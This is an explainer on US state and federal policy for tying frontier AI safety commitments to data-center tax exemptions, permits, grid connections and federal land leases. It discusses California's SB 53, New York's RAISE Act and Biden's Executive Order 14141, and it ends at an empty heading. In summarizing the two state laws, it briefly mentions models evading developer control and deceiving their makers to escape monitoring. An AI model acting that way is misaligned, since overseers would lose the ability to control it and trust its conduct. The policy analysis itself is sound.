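# Attaching frontier AI safety conditions to data-center approvals and incentives

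## What would it mean to tie a data center's approval to AI safety?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. Companies that train advanced AI models depend on very large data centers, which in turn depend on governments. A city or county has to permit the land use, and a utility has to connect the site to the grid under rules that public regulators oversee. Many states also waive sales tax on the servers. Public bodies can attach terms to these decisions, usually about noise, water, jobs or the cost of a new substation. One proposal would add a commitment by the company that trains AI models in the data center to guard against severe harm from those models.

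### Frontier models and the risks they carry

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and include computation used for later modifications of the model, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum.

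Rough arithmetic shows why 10²⁶ operations require a large building. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of a modern AI chip, would need some 3,200 years. With 100,000 such chips, the work would take about twelve days at perfect efficiency, which no real system reaches. The chips must exchange results constantly, so companies pack them close together. If each one draws a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 100 megawatts for this task alone. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, takes further computation for every request.

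Safety advocates worry chiefly about a few very large harms, roughly those covered by the definition of "catastrophic risk" that California and New York share. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human involvement to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be a crime if a person did it, or by evading its developer's control. Many advocates fear outcomes far worse than the statutory minimum. Unlike the harms a planning board normally considers, these could occur far from the data center, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it on servers elsewhere.

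### Four roles on one campus

Suppose a property company, the data-center builder, buys farmland outside a small city and applies for the rezoning, permits and grid connection. Once the data center is built, a specialist firm, the operator, runs it, including its power, cooling and security. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI then rents the data center and trains its models there. This company is the tenant, and because it trains advanced models, it is also an AI developer.

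The builder is the only company that has appeared before the planning board, but only the AI developer can decide how to test a model or whether to release it. The operator can keep thieves away from the machines that store a model, but it has no say in what the model learns. A safety condition in the builder's permit would therefore bind only a company that does not train models, unless the builder passes the obligation on through the lease or the AI developer signs its own commitment.

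Projects divide these roles differently. Alphabet, the parent of Google, builds data centers and trains frontier models, so one corporate group can hold all four roles. A 600-megawatt campus under construction in Hutto, Texas, pictured in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), carries the name of Skybox, a data-center builder. A cloud company may also rent the building and sell computing capacity to an AI developer, which then has no contract with the builder.

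### The bargain and its alternatives

Under the proposal, a government grants something a data-center project needs, and in return an AI developer accepts a safety condition, a term that requires conduct meant to reduce risks from frontier models. The government might grant a sales-tax exemption, a conditional use permit (local permission for a land use that the law allows only on stated terms), or a large-load interconnection (the process by which a utility studies and connects a very large electricity user). The developer might agree to let outside experts test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. The government would also need a remedy if the developer broke its promise, such as a clawback (a right to recover a subsidy).

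The government gains nothing by exchanging approval for a safety commitment if the AI developer would have done the same thing anyway. A term that regulates only the builder's trucks and cooling fans may be worthwhile, but it is not an AI safety condition.

Advocates could instead try to stop construction by defeating projects one at a time or by winning a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building data centers. Less computing capacity might slow the training of more capable models, which some advocates want for its own sake. But if a county rejects a project, the AI developer makes no commitment to the county and can rent capacity elsewhere.

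Governments can also approve projects on site conditions alone, which deal with local effects such as power costs, water, noise and jobs. These are sometimes set out in a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a builder promises local benefits in return for approval or support. President Trump endorsed the general idea in October 2026, when he urged builders to pay a "dividend" to their communities and wrote that unpopular projects become popular once the parties strike a financial deal, as Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported. Site conditions can make a data center better for its neighbors without adding any safety commitment for the tenant that trains models there. One permit could include both site and safety conditions, but they would compete because each concession burdens the applicant, who will make only so many.

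The remaining alternative is for a legislature to regulate AI developers directly, wherever their servers are, without offering anything in exchange. California and New York have both done this, and any safety condition would have to add to what their laws already require.

### What California and New York already require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and then, on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final law sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version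 the legislature passed in June 2025 had set them at $10 million and $30 million, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* still gives those older figures.

Both laws apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. They impose heavier duties on companies whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Brookings estimated that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities.

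Each of these large AI developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months.

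Both states also require reports of "critical safety incidents". These include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its makers to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk. The laws differ mainly in the following ways.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
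| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration of large AI developers | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The New York penalties are set out in the current statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), which has the attorney general enforce the act and bars private lawsuits under it. The state is still staffing its AI oversight office. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the hire in September. The office opened registration in November, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes'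 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will follow in 2027, when its SB 315 takes effect, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's registration rule comes closest to tying a safety condition to a place. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large AI developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A company that trained such a model in a rented data hall near Buffalo would have to register. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

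These laws leave a good deal of room for a safety condition to add requirements. Gluck observes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. The state can penalize a company for failing to publish or report, or for breaking its own framework, but the company writes that framework and so sets much of the standard by which the state judges it. A safety condition could specify the test, the tester, or what must happen when a model fails. New York may narrow the gap without such a condition, since the RAISE Act lets regulators make rules. Spangler reported that Hochul said in September the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

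### Why approvals are now worth bargaining over

A permit gives a government little bargaining power if every builder can count on getting one, but fewer builders now can. In *Q1 2026* (2026), Data Center Watch, a tracking project of the AI firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, about as many as in all of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but that was still more than half of the large projects the group began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

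The available third-quarter figures come from Relae, a climate company that counts cancellations. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reported that community opposition stopped 16 projects, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put the planned investment at $64 billion. Relae's count excludes projects that are only delayed, so the drop from 45 to 16 does not indicate that opposition is fading.

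The fines in the two state laws are small compared with these sums. The average project in the second-quarter count was worth about $1.5 billion, more than a thousand times a $1 million penalty. The comparison is crude, because a delayed project keeps most of its value and the loss may fall on the builder rather than the AI developer. Still, it suggests why someone who wants commitments from AI developers might seek them through data-center approvals as well as fines.

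Approvals are not scarce everywhere. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* describes the delays and moratoriums as real but only part of the story. Projects are also delayed for reasons other than local politics. In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* covered an estimate that up to half of the world's projects due that year could run late, partly because of power constraints and shortages of grid equipment. A builder who cannot get electricity gains little from a quick zoning vote.

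Public opposition to local data centers has grown quickly. In October, Politico found half of Americans against a data center within three miles of home, up from 28% in January. The level of opposition varies with the question. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published in May, reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, 48% strongly. A November poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, falls between the Politico and Gallup results. Opposition also crosses party lines. *America’s data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder) cites Gallup figures of 75% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

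Much of the opposition to data centers is about problems that an AI safety condition would not solve, such as water use and energy costs. Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, conducted in July and August, in which 54% said data centers are mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January, and half said they are mostly bad for home energy costs. Brookings, in its July commentary on the backlash, interprets the land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about AI itself. That is probably partly right, but a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data center rose 12 points after March, to 61%, while people's expectations about AI and their views on regulating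 it hardly changed. Perhaps people who were already uneasy about AI had found something nearby to oppose. Even so, advocates who seek a safety condition would be using bargaining power created by residents who come to hearings about their wells and electric bills.

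## Which approvals could carry a safety condition, and how much are they worth?

A data-center project needs decisions from several public bodies. A county board usually deals with the builder before construction starts. A state tax agency may also deal with the company that buys the servers, sometimes for decades. A safety condition has to apply to the AI developer and to models that do not exist yet, so its value depends on who signs for each approval and how long the government can enforce its terms. The table shows the usual arrangements, which vary by state.

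| Approval | Who decides | Main criteria | Who signs | When leverage weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemption | The legislature sets the terms, and a state agency admits each project | Investment, jobs, wages | The operator, sometimes the tenants | Once the project meets its targets, unless the law asks for more |
| Local property-tax abatement | City or county | Expected investment and revenue | The owner of the taxed property | When the abatement ends |
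| Rezoning or conditional use permit | City council, county board or planning commission | Noise, traffic, fit with nearby land | The landowner or builder | When construction begins, except for terms already in the permit |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | Emissions, withdrawals, discharges | The builder or operator | When the agency issues the permit, until renewal |
| Large-load interconnection | The utility, under a state commission's rules | Grid capacity, reliability, cost | The electricity customer, usually the builder or operator | When power starts to flow, except for operating rules |

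### Tax breaks on servers

Virginia's sales-tax exemption shows how directly a tax break can reach an AI developer. The state, the largest data-center market in the Western Hemisphere, waives sales tax on servers, chillers and backup generators, and on their replacements. According to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026), an operator must generally invest at least $150 million, create at least 50 jobs that pay 1.5 times the prevailing average wage, and sign an agreement with the state's economic development authority. The thresholds are lower in distressed localities. The exemption runs until June 2035, and operators that invest and hire more can extend it to 2040 or 2050.

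The operator of a data center that rents out space signs the Virginia Economic Development Partnership's standard *Memorandum of Understanding* with the state. Each tenant that wants to buy servers tax-free then signs a certificate that binds it to the tenant's duties in the agreement. If the operator and its tenants together miss the investment or job targets, each must repay the tax it saved, even a tenant that invested and hired as much as it had expected to.

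Virginia therefore already has a document that links an AI developer renting data-center space to a public body, and legislators could add a safety commitment to it. An AI developer that runs its own data center would sign directly with the state, using a separate Virginia Economic Development Partnership form. Neither document would cover an AI developer that buys computing capacity from a cloud company, because the cloud company buys the servers and claims the exemption. To reach that developer, the state would have to require the cloud company to pass the commitment on to its customers.

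The form gives the state most of its power early. Until the performance date, the deadline for the promised investment and jobs, the state can recover all the tax the companies have saved. Afterward the operator must still report each year, but the state may not use the reported information to change or revoke the exemption. If the operator fails to file a report, the state can stop the exemption from then on but cannot recover past savings. A safety commitment on the same schedule would lose most of its force once the project had met its targets, even if the tenant still had many models to train.

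Legislators could change that by adding a continuing duty for companies that already hold the exemption, because under the form, any change to the exemption statute automatically becomes part of existing agreements. They would meet resistance. When the state Senate tried to repeal the exemption in 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that this would amount to breaking a contract, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. A company could make much the same objection to a new safety duty.

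States already use exemptions to ask for more than jobs and investment. *States offer big incentives for data centers* (Levy, 2025) reported that Michigan's exemption requires data centers to use municipal water and clean energy and to meet efficiency standards. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, offered lawmakers the option of requiring a noise study before a company builds near homes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) described budget proposals that included cleaner backup generators by July 2031. These conditions all apply to the site, and an agency can check most of them with a meter or an inspection.

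The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 58* (2025), as its sponsor amended it that March, came closer to the structure a safety condition would need. It proposed a partial tax exemption for certified data centers, with separate certification for the owner, the operator and each tenant. A company that lost its certification would owe back taxes with penalties and interest, but a tenant would owe them only if it failed to keep its own qualification. If that qualification included a safety commitment, an AI developer that rented space and broke the commitment would lose its own tax break without affecting its landlord's.

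States do not always check compliance with their existing terms. In Texas, 138 data centers had qualified for the state's sales tax exemption by July 2026. The state had audited 20 of them and found six out of compliance, according to *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing* (Cobler, 2026). The audited sites may not be typical. Judging whether an AI developer had tested a model properly would take far more expertise than these tax audits.

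The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) describes the exemption as the normal treatment of business equipment, which states almost always exempt from sales tax. On that view, a safety condition would be a special burden on one industry, not something companies owe in return for a benefit. The argument has some force as tax policy, but Virginia already makes operators sign an agreement and meet targets in exchange for the exemption, so companies there do treat it as a deal.

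Cities and counties can offer a separate tax break by reducing the annual property tax on a data center and, in some states, on the computers inside it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends in *Economic Development* that these tax breaks last no more than three years and cover no more than half the tax. Those limits would protect local revenue, but three years would leave little time to enforce a safety condition. The institute points out that a state sales-tax exemption also waives the local share of the tax, so a county can lose revenue under terms it did not set.

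### The exemptions that states withdrew in 2026

At least 38 states offer data-center incentives. About two dozen of them were considering rollbacks by June (Bloomberg Tax, *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge*, 2026). Several states closed their programs to new applicants but left existing agreements in place. Ohio's Tax Credit Authority stopped considering applications after its May meeting (Venable, *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, 2026). Arizona will accept none from July 2026 through June 2029 (KPMG, 2026). Illinois paused new agreements on July 1, and Massachusetts is holding off on applications (Leddy, *States diverge on data center tax incentives*, 2026).

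Other states went further. Leddy reported that Maine made data centers that open after July 2026 ineligible for certain incentives, and that Nebraska's governor ended their access to the state's main incentive program. Washington has removed part of its exemption. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to remove the rest for new data centers and add rules on power, water and disclosure. His plan needs the legislature's approval. Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke the state's exemption, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026), but that vote alone does not change the law.

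Texas's data-center tax exemption costs the state more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott has made its repeal a priority for the 2027 session, MultiState reported. Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

Virginia considered repealing the exemption but chose to tax electricity instead. From July 2026 through June 2028, data-center operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year statewide. Wingfield noted that a legislative subcommittee is still studying the exemption and must make recommendations by December 15, 2026. Lawmakers also carried 46 data-center bills over to 2027, according to Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform* (2026), so they will have many bills to amend.

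Pausing an exemption is more useful for a safety condition than repealing it, because a state without an exemption has nothing to make conditional unless it brings the exemption back. Officials in Ohio, Illinois, Massachusetts and Arizona will at some point have to decide whether to reopen their programs, and on what terms. Advocates could ask for a safety condition then without taking anything away from companies that already hold agreements. They would be competing with people who want the exemptions ended permanently and others who want stronger terms on power and water.

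### Rezoning and conditional use permits

Local land-use decisions come early, and residents have the most influence over them. A rezoning changes what the law allows on a piece of land, and elected officials usually have wide discretion to refuse one. A conditional use permit might set a noise limit, a setback from homes or a schedule for testing generators. In both cases the applicant is the landowner or builder, who may not have a tenant yet.

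A permit can carry a severe penalty. AI Now recommends that localities write binding labor standards into data-center permits. If the company breaks them, the locality would revoke the permit and the certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use the building. A city could in theory do the same for a safety commitment. But closing a campus because a tenant skipped a test would cost the city tax revenue and might disrupt the operator's other customers, so an AI developer might reasonably doubt that the city would do it.

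A city's land-use leverage falls sharply once it approves a project. In most states, a builder who holds a valid permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it gains some protection against new terms. The original terms generally stay in force and bind later owners, because the permit attaches to the land. A permit could therefore carry a safety commitment for many years, but the city would have trouble updating it, and a test that suits 2026 models may be of little use for 2030 models.

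Local officials may not even have clear authority over a data center's noise. JLARC recommended that Virginia expressly authorize localities to set and enforce sound limits for data centers using measures of low-frequency noise, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*. Regulating the AI models inside a data center is much further from ordinary land-use regulation than limiting its noise, so a local safety condition would have a weaker legal basis.

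### Air and water permits

State environmental agencies issue air permits for a data center's generators. These permits typically limit emissions and running hours and require records. JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, concluded in a presentation that the state's data centers seldom use their backup generators and that existing rules largely control the harm. That leaves the agency little reason to bargain over an ordinary project. An air permit matters more if the builder wants a gas power plant on the site, as some do while they wait for a grid connection.

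Water permits often do not involve the data center. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) found that data centers in Georgia typically draw water from municipal utilities instead of their own sources. The state's Environmental Protection Division handles water allocation and permitting, but a data center supplied this way is a customer of the city's water system, so any condition would have to go into the city's service agreement.

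One advantage of these permits is that many of them expire. Federal law limits wastewater discharge permits and operating permits for major sources of air pollution to five years, so the agency can review the terms again. But it reviews them against pollution standards, and it would have trouble using those standards to justify refusing to renew a generator permit because of a dangerous model. Of the four kinds of approval, these permits are the least promising for a safety condition.

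### Grid connection in Texas

Texas is building many data centers and has a recent law on large electricity users. Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers* (2026) reported 157 data centers under construction there in April, more than in Virginia. By June, companies had asked to connect 438 gigawatts of large loads to the state's main grid, almost 90% of it for data centers, according to Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). The full queue would need about as much power as 438 large nuclear reactors produce, so much of it will probably never be built.

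Senate Bill 6 requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set connection standards for very large electricity users. The commission is carrying out the law through five projects. The main one covers users of 75 megawatts or more and deals with study fees, proof that the applicant (the company that will buy the electricity) controls the site, disclosure, and backup generation, according to Mondaq's *SB 6 implementation shaping data center future in Texas*. The utility and the grid operator, ERCOT, study whether the grid can serve the new load and what it will cost.

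The commission's draft of March 2026 would have imposed substantial financial obligations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. The final rule, adopted in September, dropped a non-refundable fee and extended the deadlines for projects to start using power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) put the abandoned fee at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus. The applicant will instead pay a flat $100,000 to begin a study, and can fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT.

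That history suggests that a safety condition would be hard to get from a utility commission. The commission gave up the fee even though deterring speculative requests is part of its job. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is outside that job, so the legislature would probably have to order a safety condition explicitly.

Texas's utility commission can attach conditions when a data center wants to share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement. Under a rule published by the Texas Secretary of State, the commission then has 60 days to deny it or approve it, with or without conditions. In July 2026 the commission approved a data center beside a wind farm on condition that the data center cut its power use rapidly in a grid emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

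Some duties also continue after connection. The commission has adopted "ride-through" rules for how data centers behave during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). If thousands of servers switch to backup power at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid. A regulator can therefore supervise a data center for as long as it uses electricity, but so far the supervision covers only electricity. Outside Texas, a dispute over federal authority makes it less certain that states will control these terms.

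### The value of an exemption for a one-gigawatt campus

A sales-tax exemption is worth roughly the cost of the exempt equipment multiplied by the tax rate. In Virginia, operators reported $33.2 billion in exempt purchases and $1.94 billion in tax savings in fiscal year 2025, or about 5.85%, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The state did not check the operators' figures, but the rate is plausible. Ohio's is 5.75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026).

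The equipment cost is less certain. At a kilowatt per chip, a one-gigawatt campus holds a million AI chips. If each costs $30,000, including its share of the servers, network and cooling equipment, the campus needs $30 billion of exempt equipment, and the exemption saves about $1.76 billion. The $30,000 is an assumption, and the savings rise or fall by about $585 million for every $10 billion change in equipment cost.

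The saving recurs because companies replace their servers. The Virginia report uses a five-year cycle, though it notes that more companies are keeping equipment longer. If the campus opened in 2027 and replaced everything at the same price in 2032, it would save about $3.5 billion before the exemption's scheduled end in 2035. The saving would average about $350 million a year over each five-year cycle. Both estimates are somewhat too high because chillers and generators last longer than chips.

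Washington's experience suggests that replacement servers account for a large part of the exemption's value. Robinson reported that the governor's office expected to raise $60 million a year by ending the exemption for replacement servers. The office expects to raise just over $25 million a year from the new proposal to end the rest of the exemption.

Virginia's new electricity tax offsets part of the saving from the exemption. A campus that drew a full gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and owe about $96 million, before any reduction under the statewide cap. That is a little over a quarter of the average annual saving.

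A local abatement can be worth nearly as much as the state exemption in a county that taxes computers every year. AI Now reports that Prince William County, Virginia, raised its rate on computer equipment to $3.70 per $100 of assessed value. If the county assessed the campus's equipment at an average of a quarter of its purchase price, to allow for depreciation, the tax would be about $278 million a year. Waiving half would cost the county about $139 million a year.

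These sums are large but not overwhelming for the companies paying for the campus. Losing exemptions raises costs by upwards of 7%, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). A real-estate broker told Levy in 2025 that lacking an exemption was "often a nonstarter" for the largest data-center companies, though that was before so many states withdrew theirs.

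Connecting earlier may be worth more than the initial sales-tax exemption. A good estimate of its value would include the profit an AI developer expects from each extra month of computing, which companies rarely disclose. The cost of idle equipment is a rough substitute. If $30 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it loses $500 million a month. At that rate, a delay of three and a half months would cost as much as the exemption saves. The loss would be smaller if the company had not yet bought the servers, and larger if it was turning away customers for lack of computing capacity.

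### Lasting and immediate leverage

The sales-tax exemption offers the most lasting leverage. Companies have to keep buying servers, and a state can withhold the exemption from the next purchase without closing a building or cutting off its power. For the one-gigawatt campus, losing the exemption on a full replacement would cost about $1.76 billion, far more than the fines in the state AI laws. The exemption also goes to whoever buys the servers, which is often the AI developer or a cloud company that supplies it. Virginia's current exemption provides much less of this leverage than it could, because the state's power to revoke it weakens after the performance date. To preserve that leverage, a legislature would have to make each new tax-free purchase depend on continued compliance.

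The grid connection offers the most immediate leverage, because the campus cannot run without power and every month of waiting is expensive. But a utility commission has little freedom to ask for commitments about AI models, and the one in Texas has just eased its terms. Unless a legislature gives commissions that power, advocates who need leverage soon will find a rezoning vote easier to use. The board can refuse for many reasons, and the builder can't start work until the board decides. A builder with no tenant yet, though, can promise only to put the safety commitment in the lease.

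## Has any government tried or proposed this?

The closest precedent for a safety condition is Executive Order 14141, which President Joe Biden signed in January 2025, six days before he left office. It offered companies federal land for AI data centers and told agencies to put terms about AI models in the leases. President Trump revoked the order that July, probably before any company had signed a lease under it. Since then, legislators and policy researchers have proposed other ways to connect data centers with AI safety, but no state appears to have enacted one.

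### The lease terms in Biden's order

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) called for the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites by the end of February 2025, invite proposals, and announce winners by June 30. The winners could lease land for a "frontier AI data center", which the order defined as one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model roughly as good as the best of its day, or better. Companies would aim to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

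Before signing a lease, applicants had to describe the AI training they planned to do on the site and the security measures they might use there. The departments would weigh safety and security among 16 criteria, which also included financing, energy efficiency and labor standards. An applicant could therefore improve its chances by offering more than the minimum.

Section 4(h) then listed ten things the leases should accomplish. Three of them bear directly on the safety or security of AI models:

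- Item (iv) required companies to follow technical standards for protecting the site's equipment and data, including model weights. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the government, and its AI Safety Institute, a unit set up to study and test AI models.
- Item (v) required the owner or operator of a data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with the institute on research and model evaluations. The purpose was to assess national-security and "other significant risks".
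- Item (vii) required owners and operators to work with the government on recurring assessments of what the models meant for national security. It also required them to offer the government access to the models on terms no worse than market rates.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. On a natural reading, a model trained on federal land would have stayed covered after the company moved it to servers elsewhere. That would have dealt with one of the main difficulties of a local safety condition, which is that a model can cause harm far from where a company trained it.

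But item (v) called only for cooperation. It did not name a test, set a deadline or specify what would happen if a model did badly. Unless the memorandum or the lease added something, a company could have taken part in an evaluation, learned that its model gave dangerous help with weapons, and released it anyway.

It also applied to whoever owned or operated the data center, and an AI developer that only rented space there might have been neither. In that case, the operator would have had to promise evaluations of models it did not control, and then get its tenant to agree to them in the lease. The order allowed one company to own a data center and another to run it, so the departments would probably have met this problem early.

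The departments also had considerable freedom to soften the terms. Under the order, they had to require each term only where they had the legal power to do so and where it was compatible with national defense and security or with the public interest. The word "shall" made the terms the default, but a department could have dropped any it judged contrary to the public interest. For example, if a leading AI developer had refused evaluations, officials could have decided that getting its data center built mattered more.

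Companies also had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of the government's environmental reviews and new transmission lines. They had to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. A company that disliked these terms could build on private land, where none of them applied.

### The revocation

Trump's Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revoked Biden's order in a single sentence and gave no reason. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), White House officials complained of "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in the old order. That complaint was not about model evaluations or the security of weights. The safety terms may have been revoked only because they were in the same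 document as contested rules on energy and labor, which is a risk of combining them.

It is very unlikely that the Energy Department signed a lease under Biden's order. Biden had six days left in office, too few to find sites, hold a competition and negotiate. The department issued its first data-center solicitation under Trump, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, on September 8, 2025, almost seven weeks after the order was revoked, according to *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The Defense Department had the same instructions and its own land, so it could have signed a lease, but it would have had to move unusually fast.

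A signed lease might have outlasted the executive order, because revoking an order changes what officials must do next but does not by itself change a contract with a company. Advocates who want a safety condition to survive a change of administration therefore have reason to care how quickly a government turns its policy into signed agreements.

Trump's order kept and expanded federal support for data centers. It directs agencies to offer federal sites and look for loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements that could support large projects. A data center can qualify with $500 million of committed investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. The order does not require AI model testing or security measures in return.

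### What federal leases ask for now

The Energy Department set out the terms it wanted for leasing about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025). The table compares the request's general lease requirements with the terms in Biden's order.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Oak Ridge solicitation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Federal technical standards | No specific requirement |
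| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Foreign involvement | Reports on investors, and limits on some participants | Majority U.S. ownership, and reviews for foreign influence throughout the lease |
| Physical security | Federal technical standards | Department security requirements for construction and use of the site |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | New generation, or a plan to work with a new project in the region |

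The department's foreign-influence reviews show that it is willing to supervise the companies on its land for years. A company must report a change in foreign ownership within 15 business days. The department can terminate the lease if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A future administration could apply the same method to model security, with regular reviews, a duty to report changes and termination as a last resort.

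The solicitation also bars subleases without the department's written approval, which the department may withhold "for any justifiable reason". If an AI developer wanted to sublease part of a campus, the department could require it to accept evaluations as a condition of approval. This would be less useful for a developer that bought computing capacity from a cloud company on the site, because it may not need a sublease.

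Local governments have less leverage over data centers on federal land. According to the solicitation, federal property inside Oak Ridge is not subject to local zoning, so the city council would have no rezoning vote to bargain with. States may keep some influence through electricity regulation. At Paducah, Kentucky, the power agreement for a federal site still needs approval from the state's Public Service Commission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

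The Oak Ridge terms never reached a signed lease. The Department of Energy received proposals but has turned them down for now to finish leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026). It had requested offers for Paducah in November 2025 in *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, citing Trump's order among others.

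In Paducah, the investment company Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the energy company NextEra will build its power supply. The private investment exceeds $100 billion. In its announcement, the department promises about 8,000 construction jobs, 600 permanent jobs and more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs. The announcement includes no commitments about AI models and names no AI developer. To impose a safety condition there, the department would have to put it in Brookfield's lease and require Brookfield to pass it on to future tenants.

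Another lease was at an earlier stage in July 2026. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River, South Carolina. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the department's criteria for its four sites included technological readiness and financial strength. Officials could still negotiate safety terms in unsigned leases, but they would be adding a subject that the competition had not asked companies to address.

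### Faster permits in return for security

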